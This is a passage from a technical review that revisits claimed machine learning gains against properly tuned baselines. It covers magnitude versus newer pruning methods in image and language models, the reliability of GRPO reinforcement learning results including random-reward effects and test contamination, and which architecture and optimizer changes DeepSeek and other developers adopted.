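|---|---|---|---|
| Filter pruning, ResNet-34 | 72.29% | 72.55% | 72.91% |
| Network Slimming, VGG-11 | 68.62% | 70.00% | 71.18% |
| Magnitude, ResNet-50, 30% sparsity | 76.06% | 74.77% | 75.70% |
| Magnitude, ResNet-50, 60% sparsity | 76.09% | 73.69% | 74.91% |

The first two methods are structured, and for both, training from scratch gave the better network. The weights that pruning kept were therefore no better as a starting point than random ones. Pruning still found a good shape for the network in some cases, but several methods use a shape that a person chose in advance. For those methods, starting from a large network makes sense only if one has already been trained. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier papers reached the opposite conclusion because they trained the small network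 with worse hyperparameters and too little computation. The same problem inflated many optimizer speedups.

For unstructured pruning, the selected weights did matter on ImageNet. Gale and colleagues confirmed this at sparsities from 50% to 98% on both of their networks. Networks trained from scratch fell further behind pruned ones as sparsity rose, and doubling the number of training steps did not close the gap.

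Both teams also tested the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin had put forward in 2018. It holds that a large network contains a small one that can train to full accuracy on its own if it starts from its original initial weights. When Liu and colleagues tested unstructured pruning on CIFAR-10, the original weights helped only at a low learning rate. For a ResNet-50 at 80% sparsity and a learning rate of 0.01, accuracy was 90.9% with the original weights and 89.7% with new random ones. At the usual rate of 0.1, the figures were 91.8% and 91.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between random seeds. New random weights at the usual rate also did better than the original weights at the low rate.

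Gale and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on their larger tasks either. Frankle and others later found that a narrower version of the hypothesis holds, in which such subnetworks reach full accuracy if they start from weights saved early in training instead of the initial ones.

### Pruning before training

Pruning at the end of training doesn't reduce the compute used for training, so several methods prune before training begins. SNIP scores each weight by $|g_i w_i|$, a rough estimate of how much the loss would change without it. GraSP is designed to keep the weights that help gradients flow. SynFlow uses no data and scores each weight by the strength of the paths through the network that contain it. Outside MNIST, none of the three papers that introduced these methods compared them with magnitude pruning after training.

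*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared three methods of pruning before training with magnitude pruning after training on four image networks, and all three did worse. SNIP and SynFlow could delete 59% of VGG-16's weights without losing accuracy, while magnitude pruning after training could delete 93%. On ResNet-50, no method that pruned at initialization kept full accuracy except at low sparsities, where random deletion also works. Magnitude pruning of the initial weights was often competitive with the three purpose-built methods.

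Frankle and colleagues then tested whether the early methods keep the important weights. They shuffled each mask, moving its zeros to random positions within the same layer. This lowers accuracy for magnitude pruning after training, but for every early method accuracy stayed the same or rose. The only useful information in the early masks was therefore how many weights to delete from each layer. Giving the weights new random initial values did not change accuracy either. With GraSP, accuracy stayed the same even when the team deleted the weights the method would have kept and kept those it would have deleted.

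SNIP and SynFlow did beat random pruning, but not for the reasons their inventors gave. This is a different kind of failure from a result that depends on a badly tuned baseline. Pruning early may still be worthwhile, since magnitude pruning after training requires training the full network first, which these methods are meant to avoid.

### The reversal in large language models

Retraining a 175-billion-parameter model is too expensive for most users, so researchers looked for ways to prune such models in one pass. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) found that one-pass magnitude pruning failed badly. The table gives perplexities on Wikipedia text at 50% sparsity, with no retraining. The OPT figures come from *SparseGPT* and the LLaMA figures from Sun and colleagues.

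| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 8.35 | 43,000 | 8.21 | – |
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.57 | 6.37 | 5.63 | 5.56 |

A perplexity of 43,000 is close to what random guessing from OPT's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give. Magnitude pruning could remove only about 10% of this model's weights before accuracy dropped noticeably.

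SparseGPT handles one layer at a time. It runs 128 text samples through the model, records the layer's inputs $X$, and looks for a mask $M$ and new weights $\hat W$ that change the layer's output as little as possible:

$$\min_{M,\hat W}\ \lVert WX - (M\odot\hat W)X\rVert^2$$

SparseGPT uses an efficient approximation of Optimal Brain Surgeon. If $H = XX^\top$, where $X$ contains the layer's inputs, deleting weight $w_m$ causes an error of $w_m^2/[H^{-1}]_{mm}$ after the other weights are adjusted to compensate. Pruning a 175-billion-parameter model takes about four hours on one GPU.

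Wanda, the method of Sun and colleagues, leaves the remaining weights unchanged. It scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ by its size times the norm of that input over the sample text:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

It then deletes the lowest-scoring weights of each output separately. Suppose an output has four weights and the method must delete two.

| Weight | Input norm | Magnitude score | Wanda score |
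|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights 0.3 and 0.1, and Wanda deletes 0.3 and 0.8. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the squared change in the output, summed over the sample text, is $0.3^2+2.0^2 = 4.09$ under magnitude pruning and $0.3^2+0.8^2 = 0.73$ under Wanda.

Wanda is close to a rediscovery of Optimal Brain Damage, which dates from 1989. When the loss in Optimal Brain Damage is the squared change in one layer's output, the curvature is $H_{jj} = 2\lVert X_j\rVert^2$, and the score $\frac{1}{2}H_{jj}w^2$ is exactly the square of Wanda's score. The idea became very useful more than thirty years later, once models had grown so large that retraining them took too much compute.

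### Why magnitude pruning fails there

Sun and colleagues point to outlier features to explain why magnitude pruning does badly on large language models. In models with more than about 6 billion parameters, a few inputs to each layer are around 100 times as large as the rest, so even a small weight on such an input can strongly affect the layer's output. This cannot be the whole explanation, because magnitude pruning also did badly on much smaller models. In Frantar and Alistarh's tests, it raised the perplexity of a 125-million-parameter OPT model from 28 to 193, while SparseGPT raised it to 37.

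The usual version of magnitude pruning, which compares all the weights in a layer with each other, was also a weaker baseline than necessary. When Sun and colleagues compared only weights that share the same input, the perplexity of magnitude-pruned LLaMA-7B fell from 17.29 to 8.86, which closes 84% of the gap to Wanda. Weights that share an input have the same input norm, so magnitude and Wanda rank them identically. This version needs no sample text and prevents any important input from losing nearly all its weights. Wanda still did better, with a perplexity of 7.26, so the input norms do help, but by much less than the comparison with the usual version suggests.

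How badly magnitude pruning fails also depends on the model. On LLaMA-2-13B, its perplexity was less than a point above Wanda's. *UniPruning* (2025) reports perplexities of 11, 118 and 3,835 for magnitude pruning on three models at 60% sparsity. A comparison on one or two models could therefore make almost any new rule look slightly or vastly better than magnitude pruning, depending on the models chosen.

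### What retraining changes

Later work suggests that the newer rules lose much of their advantage once the remaining weights are retrained. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (Wagner, Roux and colleagues, 2025) pruned models with up to 72 billion parameters, then retrained one transformer block at a time to reproduce the original block's outputs. For LLaMA-3-8B at 50% sparsity, this lowered the perplexity after Wanda pruning from 9.14 to 7.68 in 1.4 hours on one GPU. A standard lightweight form of retraining reached 7.70 but took 19 hours and used 64 times as many text samples.

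After this repair, the differences between magnitude pruning and more elaborate rules shrank as the models grew. Wagner and colleagues conclude that simple rules are competitive in large models, and that part of the apparent benefit of more elaborate rules came from compensating for a lack of retraining. In smaller models, the choice of rule still mattered.

In *Small LLMs* (2026), Xu, Lu and colleagues, including Liu and Sun, repeated the comparison with training from scratch but retrained for much longer. They trained a model with the Llama-3.1-8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, deleted half its parameters and retrained it on 50 billion more. They then trained networks of the same shape as the pruned model from random weights on either 50 or 250 billion tokens, choosing a learning rate separately for each run. The table gives average accuracy on eight tasks.

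| Method | What it deletes | Pruned | Scratch, 50 billion | Scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | layers | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| Minitron-width | channels | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| FLAP | channels | 66.5 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
| Sheared LLaMA | layers, channels, attention heads | 65.9 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| SparseGPT | single weights | 67.5 | 61.9 | 66.3 |
| Wanda | single weights | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |

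With 50 billion tokens each, the pruned networks beat those trained from scratch by 4 to 9 points, so someone who already has a large model and little data should prune it. Xu and colleagues conclude that with 250 billion tokens, training from scratch can match structured pruning but not the deletion of single weights. The evidence for that distinction is mixed. FLAP and Sheared LLaMA are structured methods and still beat training from scratch, while the 2:4 versions of Wanda and SparseGPT, which delete single weights, had worse perplexity than training from scratch. Training from scratch also needs less computation for the same number of tokens. Training a 4.5-billion-parameter network on 250 billion tokens takes only about 60% of the computation of the whole pruning pipeline, which makes the result for training from scratch more impressive.

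Wanda and SparseGPT ended within 0.6 points of each other, although SparseGPT's scoring takes far more computation. This agrees with the finding that the exact pruning rule matters less after retraining. But Xu and colleagues did not test magnitude pruning, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would have caught up too.

### Where the simple rule holds

The case for magnitude pruning is strongest when the network is retrained afterward. In tests by Frankle and colleagues, pruning in one step and then retraining kept full accuracy up to 67% sparsity on ResNet-50 and up to 96.5% on a ResNet-18 with an easier dataset. Without retraining, the limit was around 10% on OPT-175B and 30% on BLOOM-176B. A sparsity that is moderate for one network can be extreme for another. At the highest sparsities, variational dropout did better than magnitude pruning on ResNet-50, even when magnitude pruning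 got extra tuning.

Magnitude pruning also depends on how much is deleted from each part of the network. Tan, Sia and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature*, found it very effective on small or heavily regularized image networks. On larger ones, it sometimes deleted a whole layer because that layer's weights were smaller than those elsewhere. Setting each layer's sparsity separately avoids this, and the ResNet-50 result shows how much a few such adjustments can improve magnitude pruning.

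*Effective Model Pruning* (2025) argues that magnitude pruning fails in language models mainly because of the fixed 50% sparsity target, not the magnitude score. Across seven models, magnitude pruning at 50% raised perplexity by about 3 points on average, compared with about 1 point when the paper's method set the sparsity. But that method removed only 37% of the weights on average, and deleting fewer weights does less damage under any rule. Testing Wanda at the same 37% would show whether the score matters.

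Wanda is the better default for a language model that nobody will retrain. Sun and colleagues needed about half a second to compute its scores for LLaMA-7B, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT, excluding the time to run the sample text through the model. Even with a single text sample, Wanda reached a perplexity of 7.66, less than half that of standard magnitude pruning.

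## Retuned baselines in other areas, including reinforcement learning for reasoning

In language modeling, image generation and recommender systems, older methods have also caught up with newer ones once someone tuned them properly. The most recent examples come from the reinforcement learning used to train language models to reason. Weak baselines are a problem there too, the tests are often very small, and many researchers experiment on a single family of models.

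### Older cases

The earlier example of an LSTM beating newer architectures after equal tuning comes from *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017). LSTMs, the usual language models before transformers, read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The study used an automatic tuner to choose the hyperparameters for the LSTM and two newer designs, Recurrent Highway Networks and a network found by automated search. The LSTM set new records on two standard datasets, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. In an independent study, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), a plain LSTM lowered the best published perplexity by about 1 on Penn Treebank and 0.1 on WikiText-2. These margins are too small to make the LSTM much better than its rivals.

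A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to generate images and another to tell them from real ones. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared GAN variants in a large study. Most variants reached similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts, and none consistently beat the original. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) came to a similar conclusion about metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together.

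*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) managed to reproduce seven neural recommender systems and found that simpler tuned methods could beat six of them. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found the same for 11 of 12 systems, all from prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018. The winning methods included nearest-neighbor rules, which recommend what similar users liked.

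### Baselines that lacked real tricks

A baseline can also be weak because it lacks improvements that work. ResNet-50, an image network from 2015, scored 76.69% on ImageNet in the pruning experiments by Gale and colleagues. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) trained the same architecture with newer methods and reached 80.4%, about a sixth fewer errors. In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), ResNets with better training and scaling outperformed EfficientNets, a newer family of image networks, at every size. The changes tried included longer training, random distortions of the training images, slightly softened labels and lower weight decay.

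These results weaken the case for architectures whose inventors compared them with a ResNet trained the old way. They are also good evidence for training tricks, since several published changes together produced a large gain. But some of that gain required extra computation, because the new recipes train for longer.

### How GRPO works

Reinforcement learning for reasoning mostly uses questions whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. The model writes answers, the program gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. A popular algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and GRPO gives each answer an advantage:

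$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answers then get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. If all eight are correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

GRPO then adjusts the model to increase

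$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\Big(q_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(q_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, and $q_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ in that answer divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps $q_{i,t}$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Once a rewarded token has become $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely, GRPO stops raising its probability until the model writes new answers. Many versions also penalize the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

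### Thirty questions

AIME'24, a popular test of mathematical reasoning, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the score varies between runs. If a model had a 30% chance of solving each question, its score would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3\times0.7/30}$, or 8.4 points.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and saw scores on AIME'24 vary by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, also changed scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computer cluster changed them by up to 8 points.

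They then retested published models, using the same software for all of them, the best decoding settings for each, and ten runs on each of the small tests. The table gives some of the average scores. AIME'25 is a newer set of 30 questions, and MATH-500 has 500.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| + Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
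| + STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| + FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| + DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| + Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Among the models built on R1-Distill 1.5B, they accepted only DeepScaleR's gains as robust. That judgment may be too strict, because STILL-3's lead of 6.0 points on AIME'24 is 2.6 times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance in a single comparison. However, the lead shrank to 1.7 points on AIME'25.

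Reinforcement learning did help models that had not already been trained on worked solutions. Oat-Zero raised MATH-500 accuracy by 15 points, but stayed below Qwen's own instruction-tuned version and gained almost nothing on AIME'25. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by larger models brought bigger and more consistent gains. The comparison is not quite fair, because reinforcement learning doesn't need a stronger model to learn from.

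Repeated evaluation removes only some of the luck, because each of these models came from a single training run. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (2026), GRPO seemed to improve a small agent that carries out tasks on websites. Six further training runs averaged 49.7%, about the same as the supervised model they started from. Higher learning rates made the agent much worse.

### Gains from random rewards

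In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model from Alibaba, with five kinds of reward. One rewarded correct answers, as usual. The others rewarded answers that matched the model's own majority answer, answers that matched a particular wrong answer, any answer in the requested format, and answers picked at random. All five raised accuracy on MATH-500, and random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

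On Llama and OLMo models, the random and wrong rewards usually had no effect or did harm. Shao and colleagues also retested two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the majority answer on the test questions and one that trains on a single example. Both worked on Qwen models but often brought no gain on the others. Researchers had missed this because so many tested only on Qwen.

Part of the gain on Qwen may come from a weak baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had underreported the starting model's accuracy. *Spurious Rewards* reports 49.4% before training, whereas *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu also worked on, reports 64.3%. The table shows how much the baseline affects the gain.

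| Reward | After training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Majority answer | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Wrong answer | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Format only | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column may understate the gains, since better evaluation settings might also raise the scores after training. A reader raised this in a comment on the LessWrong version of the critique. The critics agreed that all the models should be re-evaluated the same way, but they knew of no published weights for the trained models. They narrowed their claim to asking whether reinforcement learning has improved a model's reasoning if different settings at test time can raise its accuracy.

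In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, members of the original team added an irrelevant passage of text to the prompt, and accuracy rose by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as with random rewards. Changing the prompt was enough to expose the baseline's weakness, whereas researchers had to retune and retrain the LSTM and GAN baselines to expose theirs.

### Why would random rewards help?

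Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were correct 61% of the time, compared with 35% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Shao and colleagues then made the untrained model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, which raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Random rewards therefore seem to have strengthened an existing tendency in Qwen that happened to work well for that model.

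It is less clear how random rewards could strengthen any habit, because the average advantage of every answer is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token has a probability of 0.9. The upper clipping limit is $0.9\times1.2 = 1.08$, which no probability can reach, so clipping never restricts rewards for this token. The lower limit is $0.9\times0.8 = 0.72$, and clipping stops penalties from pushing the probability further below that. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach both limits, at 0.012 and 0.008. Over many steps, this difference should make the model favor the tokens it already preferred even more.

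When the team switched clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, although individual runs still got better or worse by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted toward the action more likely at the start, but REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without clipping, did not.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They derive an upper bound on the effect of clipping and argue that the effect is too small to teach the model anything useful, though it makes the model's answers less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contradicts the view that only Qwen's math models benefit.

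A third explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On a newer test, neither model did so for any question. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on new, generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards made it worse.

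This is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's training data. It is weaker evidence that memorization explains the gains, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more than novelty. For example, a habit that helps with word problems may be useless for arithmetic. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the cause of the gains as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that when the questions were strings of random tokens, the results of random-reward training depended heavily on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a math problem.

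All these explanations rely on something the model had before reinforcement learning began. A large gain on Qwen is therefore poor evidence for a new training method, whichever explanation is right. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on several model families and including random rewards as a control.

### Variants of GRPO under equal conditions

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, every named variant of GRPO changes only one or two parts of the algorithm. Dr. GRPO, for instance, no longer divides by the standard deviation or the answer's length. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit and replaces questions whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

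The most careful retest, *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), compared plain GRPO with 11 variants that change which data the model learns from. It used Qwen2.5-7B, with 12 training seeds each and 12 tests in math, logic and science. Plain GRPO raised the average score by 7.76 points, from 42.0 to 49.8. None of the variants differed from its control by more than the measurement uncertainty. The table shows five of them.

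| Change | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only questions of medium difficulty (stricter than DAPO) | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 |
| Keep the answers whose rewards vary most | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 |
| Keep the three answers with the most reward per token | −0.90 | −1.87 to 0.08 |
| Give improbable tokens less weight | −0.28 | −1.15 to 0.60 |
| Favor subjects with large advantages | +0.61 | −0.02 to 1.25 |

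Small gains are still possible given the intervals, but no change is likely to add more than about 1.6 points. Keeping the half of the answers with the largest advantages seemed the best selection method with only three seeds, but it fell below the baseline with all 12. Two control groups in the experiment both drew equally from the three subjects, yet their averages differed by 0.77 points, more than any of the 11 changes gained.

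The choice of tests also mattered. Liang and colleagues ranked nine methods on an instruction-tuned Qwen model by all 12 tests and again by six of them, five of which were in math. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33, so researchers who reported only the six could have recommended a method that did poorly overall.

The published methods may still work as intended, because Liang and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters for everything and trained for only 300 steps. Their difficulty filter was also stricter than DAPO's. It kept only questions for which two or three of the five answers were correct, and it did not replace the questions it discarded. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to rate image quality, DAPO with replacement did slightly better than GRPO, raising the correlation with the true ratings by less than 0.01. But it needed 87% more answers and about 40% more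 training time, so the team went back to GRPO.

Changes to the formula have had similarly small effects. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested four versions on a model with about 1 billion parameters, with two seeds each. Dr. GRPO did best, but it beat standard GRPO by only 0.3 points with one seed and 1.8 with the other. Two runs of the same version differed by up to 1.8 points. The prompt had a far larger effect. GRPO more than doubled accuracy when the prompt contained three worked examples but hardly changed it when the prompt was only the question.

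In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), GRPO variants designed to keep a model's solutions diverse preserved no more distinct approaches than plain GRPO. Mixed-policy methods, which combine learning from written solutions with reinforcement learning, have also done worse than a proper baseline. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that doing the two in sequence gave better math results than all the mixed methods, even with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500 and with less computation.

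Plain GRPO has a much clearer benefit than its variants. Besides the gain on Qwen, Liang and colleagues found that plain GRPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 10.9 to 21.1 points. Both comparisons are with the model before training, so they don't show that GRPO beats simpler training methods.

### Which changes matter in longer runs

Short experiments can also miss a real improvement. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes how the average reward $R$ grows with compute $C$ by an S-shaped curve:

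$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the reward before training, $A$ is the ceiling it approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the gain, and $B$ is the steepness of the curve. In a hypothetical example, two methods both have $R_0 = 0$ and $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 0.6 and reaches half of it after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.7 but takes 3,000 GPU-hours to reach half of it. After 500 GPU-hours, the first method is ahead by 0.20 to 0.10. After 16,000 GPU-hours, the second is ahead by 0.59 to 0.56.

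The project used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The researchers combined the best choices they had found into one recipe, then reversed them one at a time. Most reversals left the performance ceiling about the same, though the full recipe used compute most efficiently. In separate tests, the form of the loss and the use of 32-bit precision did change the ceiling, but their importance may vary across settings. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), another broad comparison, found that the benefit of most reinforcement learning techniques depends heavily on the model, data, reward and hyperparameters.

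## What large developers adopted and what adoption shows

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives one of the most detailed public recipes for training a very large model. The larger of its two models uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. Training it took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A component that wasted 5% of this would waste enough computation for about 2,900 of the 1.2-billion-parameter runs in the 2026 transformer retest. DeepSeek therefore has a strong reason to use only what works, but its choices also reflect caution, imitation and the cost of running the finished model.

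### What has changed since 2017

The table compares the original transformer with two later recipes. The middle column is the baseline that Zhao and colleagues modeled on Meta's Llama 2.

| Part | Original transformer (2017) | Llama 2 style (2023) | DeepSeek-V4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | $\max(0,\cdot)$ | SwiGLU | SwiGLU with capped values |
| Normalization | LayerNorm after each layer | RMSNorm before each layer | RMSNorm, also on queries and keys |
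| Token positions | Fixed waves added to the input | Rotary | Rotary, on 64 entries of each vector |
| Attention | Separate keys and values for each head | Groups of heads share keys and values | All heads share compressed keys and values |
| Feed-forward layer | One | One | 6 of 256 or 384 experts per token, plus a shared one |
| Residual connection | Plain sum | Plain sum | Four streams with learned mixing |
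| Optimizer | Adam | AdamW | Muon, with AdamW for some parameters |

Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so an attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. Experts are alternative feed-forward layers, and the model picks a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B picks 8 of 128, according to Khona and colleagues.

Large developers adopted the simplest changes, which also performed well in small controlled tests. SwiGLU, RMSNorm and mixture-of-experts all did well in the 2021 retest. Normalizing queries and keys was part of the three best changes at 3 billion parameters in 2026.

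They also agree on keeping softmax attention, though DeepSeek, like Softpick's inventors, lets the weights add up to less than 1. It adds a learned number $s$ for each head to the denominator:

$$\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k} + e^{s}}$$

where $z_j$ is the score of token $j$. If four tokens all score 0 and $s = 3$, their weights add up to only 0.17.

Much of the new attention design is mainly intended to reduce the computation and memory needed for long texts, and has little to do with training. At a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the key-value memory that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, combines three layers of linear attention with each ordinary attention layer. Linear attention keeps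 a summary of fixed size instead of every key and value. Performer, an earlier linear attention method, fell further behind the standard transformer as models grew. A company may accept a slightly worse loss per token if the model becomes much cheaper to run, so adoption of an attention variant is poor evidence that it improves training.

### How long adoption took

RMSNorm was published in 2019 and SwiGLU in 2020. Llama 2 used both in 2023, so they reached a major open model within four and three years, respectively. Muon was adopted faster. It appeared in 2024, and Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2 in 2025. But Shampoo, which computes nearly the same update, dates from 2018, so the underlying idea took about seven years to reach Kimi K2.

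Engineering problems caused part of that delay. Large training runs split the optimizer's running averages across many processors. AdamW works with any split, but Muon and SOAP need whole matrices, which the usual split breaks up. Khona and colleagues had to write a new system that assigns complete layers to processors. They say few developers had used such optimizers at scale because of the computation required and numerical instability. A long delay is therefore weak evidence that nobody had noticed a good idea.

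### Muon in large models

In 2025, Moonshot added weight decay to Muon and matched the size of its updates to AdamW's. DeepSeek later copied both changes and set the typical update size to 0.18, close to Moonshot's 0.2.

Another difficulty was that attention scores could grow too large. When they do, Moonshot's QK-Clip shrinks the query and key weights that produce them. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that DeepSeek did not need QK-Clip because normalizing the queries and keys already limits the scores.

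DeepSeek also made Muon's update more exact. It runs eight iterations with the standard coefficients and then two with $(a,b,c) = (2,\,-1.5,\,0.5)$. The standard iterations can leave a singular value at 0.70, which the last two iterations raise to 0.97 and then 1.00.

In its next model, DeepSeek relied on AdamW even less. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters, not counting a separate lookup memory. V4 still used AdamW for the token embeddings and the output layer. V4.1 trains them with a method that repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of the update to equal size, which DeepSeek found worked better than Adam and used less memory. The company also began applying Muon separately to the query and key weights of each attention head. It reports that this beat ordinary Muon in its own tests and says that work on Kimi K3 and on GLM-5, from the Chinese company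 Z.ai, confirmed the advantage.

At least three developers have trained very large models with Muon, and two of them kept it for a later generation. Muon's gain is therefore unlikely to vanish entirely at scale. But Ranganath still described AdamW as the dominant optimizer for large-scale pretraining in 2026.

Adoption also doesn't show how large the gain is. DeepSeek says it chose Muon for faster convergence and better stability. The smaller V4 model beat V3.2 on most tests with about a third as many active parameters, for example by 68.3 to 65.5 on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. But DeepSeek had changed the architecture, data and optimizer together, and it trained the smaller V4 model on 32 trillion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3.

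### Did DeepSeek-V3 use Hyper-Connections?

The 2026 retest seems to conflict with large developers' choices on residual connections. In that retest, Hyper-Connections lost 2.0 points at 1.2 billion parameters, and training diverged at 3 billion. But Zhao and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, used the method.

DeepSeek's own papers indicate that V3, its 671-billion-parameter model, did not use Hyper-Connections. The summary of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the model's new attention, experts, load balancing and training objective, but not Hyper-Connections. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), also from DeepSeek, cites V3 as an example of a model with ordinary residual connections. *DeepSeek-V4* then presents a modified form of Hyper-Connections as an upgrade over V3. The claim that the original method had worked at 671 billion parameters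 is therefore mistaken, as is any argument that the method needs that scale.

DeepSeek also found the original method unstable. If the rows of $X_l$ are the parallel copies, or streams, of a token's vector before layer $l$, and $F_l$ is the layer, Hyper-Connections computes

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l)$$

$A_l$ combines the streams into one input, $C_l$ distributes the output among them, and $B_l$ mixes the streams. The original method doesn't limit $B_l$, so small amplifications can compound. For example, if $B_l$ multiplies each of two streams by 1.1 and adds 0.2 times the other, their total grows by a factor of 1.3 per layer, or about 2,600 over 30 layers. In a 27-billion-parameter model, Xie and colleagues measured amplification of up to about 3,000, and the loss suddenly rose around step 12,000.

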